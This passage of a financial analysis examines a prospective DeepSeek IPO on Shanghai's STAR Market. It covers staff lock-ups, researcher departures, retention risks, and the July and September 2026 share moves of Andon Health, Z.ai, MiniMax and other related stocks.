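Staff who hold their shares through a partnership controlled by Liang could also come under his longer lock-up. For four years after their own lock-up ends, core technical staff may sell no more than a quarter of their pre-listing shares each year, though they can carry forward any unused allowance. Even if they resign, they remain subject to the ban on selling while the company is unprofitable, and a large option expense could delay the profit that would end the ban.

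A listing would do little to help existing option holders sell before about 2030, unless they exercised well before the application. The main benefit would come from grants made after the listing, which staff could turn into cash much sooner. STAR companies may have plans covering up to 20% of their shares, and the ban on new plans ends with the listing. That should help DeepSeek compete for new hires.

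### Whether the departures threaten the application

The rule requires core technical staff to be stable for the two years before an application. If DeepSeek applied in April 2027, that period would start in April 2025 and include all the reported moves in the first table. Waiting a few months would not help, because Guo's departure would remain within the two years until about spring 2028.

Under review guidance, core technical staff normally include technical and research heads, leading members of the research department and the main inventors. DeepSeek would draw up its own list, but reviewers could compare it with the names on its published papers. They would consider what proportion of directors, senior managers and core technical staff, taken together, had changed, and how much the departures had harmed the business. Ten of nearly 300 authors is a small proportion, but the four named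 researchers would be a fifth of the combined group if it had only 20 people.

DeepSeek has a good case that the departures did not harm it, since it released V4 in April 2026, after at least three of the four researchers had left. The counterargument is that its models have slipped in the rankings. Huxiu noted that R1 ranked second on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in January 2025, while V4.1 Flash ranked 14th in October 2026. But Flash is DeepSeek's smaller model, and a chip shortage or stronger competition could explain the fall as well as the departures do.

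The exchange is therefore more likely to question DeepSeek about the departures so far than to refuse the listing over them. Another run of senior departures in 2027 would be more dangerous, because DeepSeek could no longer say the problem was over. Options that staff forfeit if they leave before the listing would reduce that risk.

### Whether staff who can sell will stay

Once employees have earned their options and can sell the shares, they have less financial reason to stay and more money to start a company. A commentator on Huxiu warned in July that DeepSeek could lose investors and researchers at the same time in about five years, when the first-round lock-up ends and staff options unlock.

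Investors are willing to fund startups led by well-known researchers. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026. Two months later he was starting a company, which raised money at a $2 billion valuation with no product or revenue, according to 万. Most former DeepSeek staff have joined other companies or returned to universities, 投资界 found, but few had DeepSeek shares they could sell.

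Research on earlier IPOs partly supports the worry. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Shai Bernstein (2015) compared American companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and withdrew. To separate the effect of listing from other differences between the companies, he used movements in the Nasdaq index shortly after filing, which affected whether an IPO went ahead. Companies that listed tended to lose skilled inventors, though they also attracted new ones, and the inventors who stayed produced less influential patents. American lock-ups typically last only about six months, so any similar effect at DeepSeek would probably come years later.

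Z.ai and MiniMax are closer comparisons, but they only listed in January 2026. Under Hong Kong's reporting code, companies must publish staff turnover or explain why they have not, and reports for 2026 are due by the end of April 2027. A falling share price is another risk. By September, Z.ai's market value had fallen to less than half its peak. Staff with options from before the IPO could still have large gains, but anyone granted options at the peak price would gain nothing by exercising them.

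Money may also matter less at DeepSeek than elsewhere. In the transcript published by Huxiu, Liang said the first few dozen employees would not have joined if they had been thinking of a listing. He also said assigned projects should take up no more than half of researchers' time, leaving the rest for their own ideas. A shortage of computing power limits how many of those ideas they can test, so buying chips with the IPO money might do as much to keep some researchers as granting more options would.

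The private rounds gave some firms that might have lured away DeepSeek's researchers a reason not to. Tencent, which hired Wang Bingxuan in 2025, now owns about 4% of DeepSeek, and venture firms that might have backed a breakaway company are shareholders too. At a meeting with investors in the first half of 2026, Liang called team stability the one interest he could not give up, and 投资界 took this as a request not to recruit his staff.

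These ties and the long lock-ups make a wave of departures soon after the listing unlikely. The risk should grow around 2030 and 2031, when much of the older equity can be sold. DeepSeek could limit it by granting new options every year, so that people who sell their old shares still have unvested options to stay for.

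## How the market reacted

DeepSeek has no publicly traded shares, so investors who wanted to act on its listing plan had to trade shares in other companies, such as its reported sponsor, shareholders or rivals. Some of those share prices moved sharply, but in nearly every case other news explains the move at least as well.

### The mainland market on 9 and 10 September

The Reuters report was circulating in Chinese by 14:38 on 9 September, 22 minutes before mainland exchanges closed at 15:00 and 82 minutes before regular trading ended in Hong Kong. The mainland session lasts four hours, so that day's mainland figures mostly measure trading before the news. The first full day of trading after the report was 10 September.

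The prospect of a DeepSeek listing evidently did not lift the STAR Market as a whole. The STAR 50, an index of 50 large STAR Market companies, opened higher on 9 September but closed down 0.69%, according to 香港商報's *【A股收評】科創50指數高開低走跌0.69% 煤炭股逆勢走強* (2026). The Shanghai Composite rose 0.28%. 金融界's *A股收评* (2026) reported an identical 0.69% fall in the STAR 50 for 10 September, which may be a copying error. The broader STAR Composite fell 1.12% that day, according to 央广网's *9月10日A股收评* (2026), while the Shanghai Composite lost 0.43%.

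Shares could have fallen for several other reasons. The brokerage CSC Financial blamed three days of falling US shares, oil above $100 a barrel and a growing chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates. China's rejection of the American distillation accusation was also in the headline of 新浪网's *A股特别提示（9-10）* (2026), a notice to investors published before the market opened.

There is no clear evidence that CITIC Securities' shares reacted. In its closing report for 9 September, 金融界 highlighted coal, shipping and gold shares and did not mention CITIC. A single mandate without a signed tutoring agreement matters little to a brokerage of CITIC's size, and CITIC's own stake in DeepSeek did not become public until November.

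The same is true of DeepSeek's largest outside shareholders. Tencent was down nearly 2% at midday on 10 September, in line with the Hang Seng Tech Index, which was down 2.07%, 钛媒体 reported. At DeepSeek's reported valuation of 500 billion yuan, Tencent's 10 billion yuan investment in June would have been worth about 14 billion yuan, less than 1% of Tencent's own value. CATL's stake would have been worth about 7 billion yuan. CATL is one of the largest members of the ChiNext index, which slipped 0.14% on 9 September and 0.49% the next day. Those declines show no sign of a jump in CATL's shares, although falls in other stocks could have hidden a small one.

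### Z.ai and MiniMax

DeepSeek's listed rivals had a much worse day on 10 September. By 10:15, Z.ai was down more than 6% and MiniMax more than 5%, according to 每日经济新闻's *恒生科技指数盘中跌超2%，恒生指数跌1.1%* (2026), and both fell further before the close. Trading on the surrounding days makes it doubtful that investors were selling them to make room for DeepSeek in their portfolios.

| Selected day, 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax | Hang Seng Tech Index |
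|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Down over 19% | Down over 9% | −0.21% |
| 8 September | Down over 10% | Down over 5% | −1.61% |
| 10 September | Down over 10% | Down over 8% | −2.04% |
| 11 September | Down over 3% | Down over 7% | −0.23% |
| 17 September | Up over 2% | Up over 7% | −0.34% |
| 23 September | Down over 12% | Down over 3% | −1.33% |

Z.ai had already fallen by more than 10% on 8 September, the day before the report, according to *港股齐跌，恒生科技跌超1.6%* (杜, 2026). Moves of this size were also common later in the month, according to 第一财经's closing bulletins for 17 and 23 September.

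Shares in other software companies fell just as much on 10 September, including two that a DeepSeek IPO would not obviously hurt. 杜 listed drops of about 10% for Manycore, which makes interior-design software, and Unisound, a speech-recognition company.

DeepSeek had also given investors a more immediate reason to sell shares in its rivals. On 9 September it announced lower prices for its Flash models from noon the next day, 财闻 reported. The off-peak price per million tokens fell from 1.5 yuan to 1 yuan for new input and from 4.5 yuan to 4 yuan for output. Peak prices were double those rates. The cuts reversed part of the August increase. OpenAI was also cutting some prices, according to 钛媒体. Cheaper competing models can take customers from Z.ai and MiniMax within days, whereas a DeepSeek IPO was many months away.

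The IPO report may have added to the selling, but daily prices are not enough to separate its effect from that of the price cuts and a slide that had already begun.

### The first IPO reports in July

Technology shares had already fallen before Bloomberg and Reuters published the first IPO reports on 14 and 15 July. On 10 July the STAR 50 fell 5.53%, according to 香港商報, and Z.ai dropped more than 19% in Hong Kong, 第一财经 reported. Z.ai had announced its discounted share sale the day before, which probably explains its fall, since the DeepSeek reports came out days later.

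The most striking move that week was in Andon Health, the medical device maker also known as Jiuan Medical, which owns an indirect stake in DeepSeek. Its shares rose 43% in four trading days:

| Day | Share price move | News |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Up 10%, the daily limit | Bloomberg's report; Andon's profit forecast, after the close |
| 15 July | Up 10% | Reuters' report |
| 16 July | Up about 7.5% | Andon's disclosure of its DeepSeek stake, after the close |
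| 17 July | Up 10% | Trading after the disclosure |

These daily moves are calculated from prices in 证券时报's *九安医疗大单封涨停 近4日斩获3板* and the accompanying bulletins. On 14 July, Andon forecast a first-half profit of 2.8 billion to 3.4 billion yuan, roughly three to four times the year-earlier figure, because of gains on its technology investments. 第一财经's *002432，涨停、炸板又涨停* (2026) attributed the week's rise to that forecast.

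The forecast came out at 19:16, so it cannot explain the rise earlier that day unless some investors anticipated it. Bloomberg's report might explain it, if it appeared before the close. But 投资界 had already traced Andon's money to DeepSeek on 1 July, so the stake itself was not a surprise. Several other health-care shares also rose sharply on 16 July. The IPO reports probably helped Andon, but it is impossible to say by how much.

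### What Andon's stake was worth

At the valuation of 500 billion yuan then being discussed for the second round, Andon's holding was worth:

0.21% × 500 billion = 1.05 billion yuan

Andon had paid 750 million yuan, so its paper gain was 300 million. Andon's own market value was 36.9 billion yuan on 17 July. The 43% rise over the four days implies a starting value of about 25.8 billion and a gain of 11.1 billion, more than ten times the value of the entire DeepSeek holding and 37 times the paper gain on it. For the stake alone to justify the increase, DeepSeek would have had to be worth about 5.6 trillion yuan.

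Andon's other investments explain some of the difference. *九安医疗投资沐曦股份120万股获利9.3亿、投资DeepSeek占0.21%估值* (股友7d91280o09, 2026), an anonymous post on a retail investors' forum, valued the DeepSeek stake at 1 billion yuan and a 2% stake in Moonshot at 4.4 billion, and added a gain of 930 million on the chip designer MetaX. These figures are unverified, but they illustrate how buyers were thinking. Even if they are right, they total only 6.3 billion yuan, and Andon already owned these investments before its shares rose sharply.

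Anhui Korrun's own stake in DeepSeek, held through a fund, is even smaller at 0.0114%, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek据报备战科创板IPO 相关参股公司有望受益* (2026). At a DeepSeek valuation of 500 billion yuan, that stake is worth 57 million yuan.

### Why investors buy such shares, and how they lose

Most people cannot buy shares in DeepSeek because Liang chose its private investors. A listed company with an indirect stake is one of the few substitutes they can buy through an ordinary brokerage account. Some buyers may believe the stake is undervalued. Others may simply expect more people to buy after them, so the stake's actual size hardly matters to them.

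Financial websites help to organise this trade. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek备战IPO！V4.1 Flash蓄势待发 概念股或迎多重催化(附股)* (2026) appeared at 07:48 on 10 September and promoted "concept stocks" that might benefit from the IPO and a forthcoming model. 财联社 followed at 08:35, still before the market opened, with a list that named Korrun and Andon. Neither company was among the risers that 金融界 or 央广网 singled out at the close. This is weak evidence, because 39 shares reached their daily limit and only some of them were named, but it does not support the idea that the September report set off another surge like July's.

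Daily price limits can prolong a surge because a share that has risen by 10% cannot trade any higher that day, and buyers whose orders go unfilled may try again the next morning. On 17 July, orders for more than 13 million Andon shares were waiting at the limit price of 79.20 yuan. They were worth just over 1 billion yuan, about as much as Andon's stake in DeepSeek. Some buyers were using borrowed money. Outstanding margin loans on the shares had grown by 15% the day before, to 1.34 billion yuan.

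The companies often warn against the trade. In its statement of 16 July, Andon said its business had not changed significantly and attributed the price swings to market sentiment and speculation on popular themes. It described its DeepSeek stake as very small, with no control, limited access to information and no guarantee of a timely exit. Andon had issued a similar warning in May, after an earlier jump, saying it did not charge separately for the AI tools in its diabetes business (gmt8press, *Jiu An Medical (002432.SZ)*, 2026). The shares still rose by the daily limit the day after the July warning.

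Such shares can also fall back quickly. On 16 July, Andon reached its limit in the morning but closed below it. The next day the price fell below the limit at about 13:39 and took about 20 minutes to return. Neither reversal was large, but anyone who buys at the limit with borrowed money depends on new buyers the next day. Mainland rules make this riskier because investors cannot sell shares on the day they buy them.

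The first-round lock-up may also prevent Andon from selling its stake until long after the excitement has passed.

### What brokers said

The most favourable comment came from CITIC Securities, an interested party as DeepSeek's reported sponsor and, it later emerged, an investor. In a research note that 财联社 quoted on 10 September, CITIC praised DeepSeek's models and technical ability and said it expected progress in recruitment, training and business. It remained positive about the Chinese AI supply chain led by DeepSeek. The quoted passage mentions the first funding round but not an IPO, so CITIC may have written it before the September report.

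Other brokers were commenting on the wider market. Huatai Securities recommended companies working on foundation models, computing and AI safety, but it based this on the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and possible changes in model design. Wanlian Securities favoured leading AI companies for the longer term and also recommended high-dividend shares. CSC Financial was more cautious, saying that little new money was entering the market and that investors were mostly moving existing funds between sectors.

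None of these three notes, as quoted in the market reports, cited DeepSeek's IPO as a reason to buy or sell. Andon, one of the companies that stood to gain from the enthusiasm, made the most direct case against buying DeepSeek-related shares.

### Whether a giant IPO draws money from other shares

Investors might sell other technology shares to buy into a DeepSeek IPO, particularly when new money is as scarce as CSC described.

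The direct effect is smaller than it may seem, because only the money raised in the offering passes from investors to the company. When someone buys the new shares on the first day of trading, the seller receives the cash and can put it into something else. Individual applicants in Shanghai also pay only after they win an allocation, and they must already hold other Shanghai shares to qualify, which gives them a reason not to sell everything beforehand. The 57.9 billion yuan that CXMT raised in July was equal to about 3.5% of mainland share trading on 10 September, one of the quietest days of the year. This comparison makes the offering look smaller than it was, though, because the same money can change hands many times in a day.

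If its price soars, a large listing can also lead many fund managers to sell other technology shares, because those who want to hold the company in proportion to its size must raise the money to buy it. CXMT's shares sold for 8.66 yuan in the IPO and opened at 49.50 yuan on 27 July, and the company's value reached 3.3 trillion yuan, according to The Standard (2026). Large first-day rises are common because mainland regulators try to keep IPO valuations low to protect retail investors, according to Fortune (2026).

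The STAR Market's behaviour around that listing does not settle the question. The 5.53% fall on 10 July came 17 days before CXMT began trading, which would fit investors raising cash in advance. Liu (2026), in *CXMT’s mega IPO draws frenzy from retail investors to DeepSeek founder’s fund*, described intense demand for the offering six days after the fall. But Z.ai fell much further in Hong Kong on the same day for company-specific reasons, and global technology shares were also selling off in July. CXMT's success despite that sell-off shows that there was plenty of money for one popular new share, but not where the money came from.

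A second, smaller case is the chip designer Enflame, which opened 188% above its offer price on 11 September, according to 金融界, while the STAR 50 opened 1.31% lower. By midday the STAR 50 was down 2.99%, 每日经济新闻 reported. The whole market was again falling after a jump in oil prices, and the Shenzhen Component was down 2.34%. At the close, the STAR Composite had lost 1.45% and the Shanghai Composite 1.18%, according to 每日经济新闻. The two differed by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so if Enflame drew money away from other STAR stocks, the effect was probably small.

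DeepSeek's offering would be a better test if it came in a calmer month. The most informative comparison would be between existing STAR shares and the rest of the mainland market, from the announcement of the subscription date until a few weeks after trading begins.
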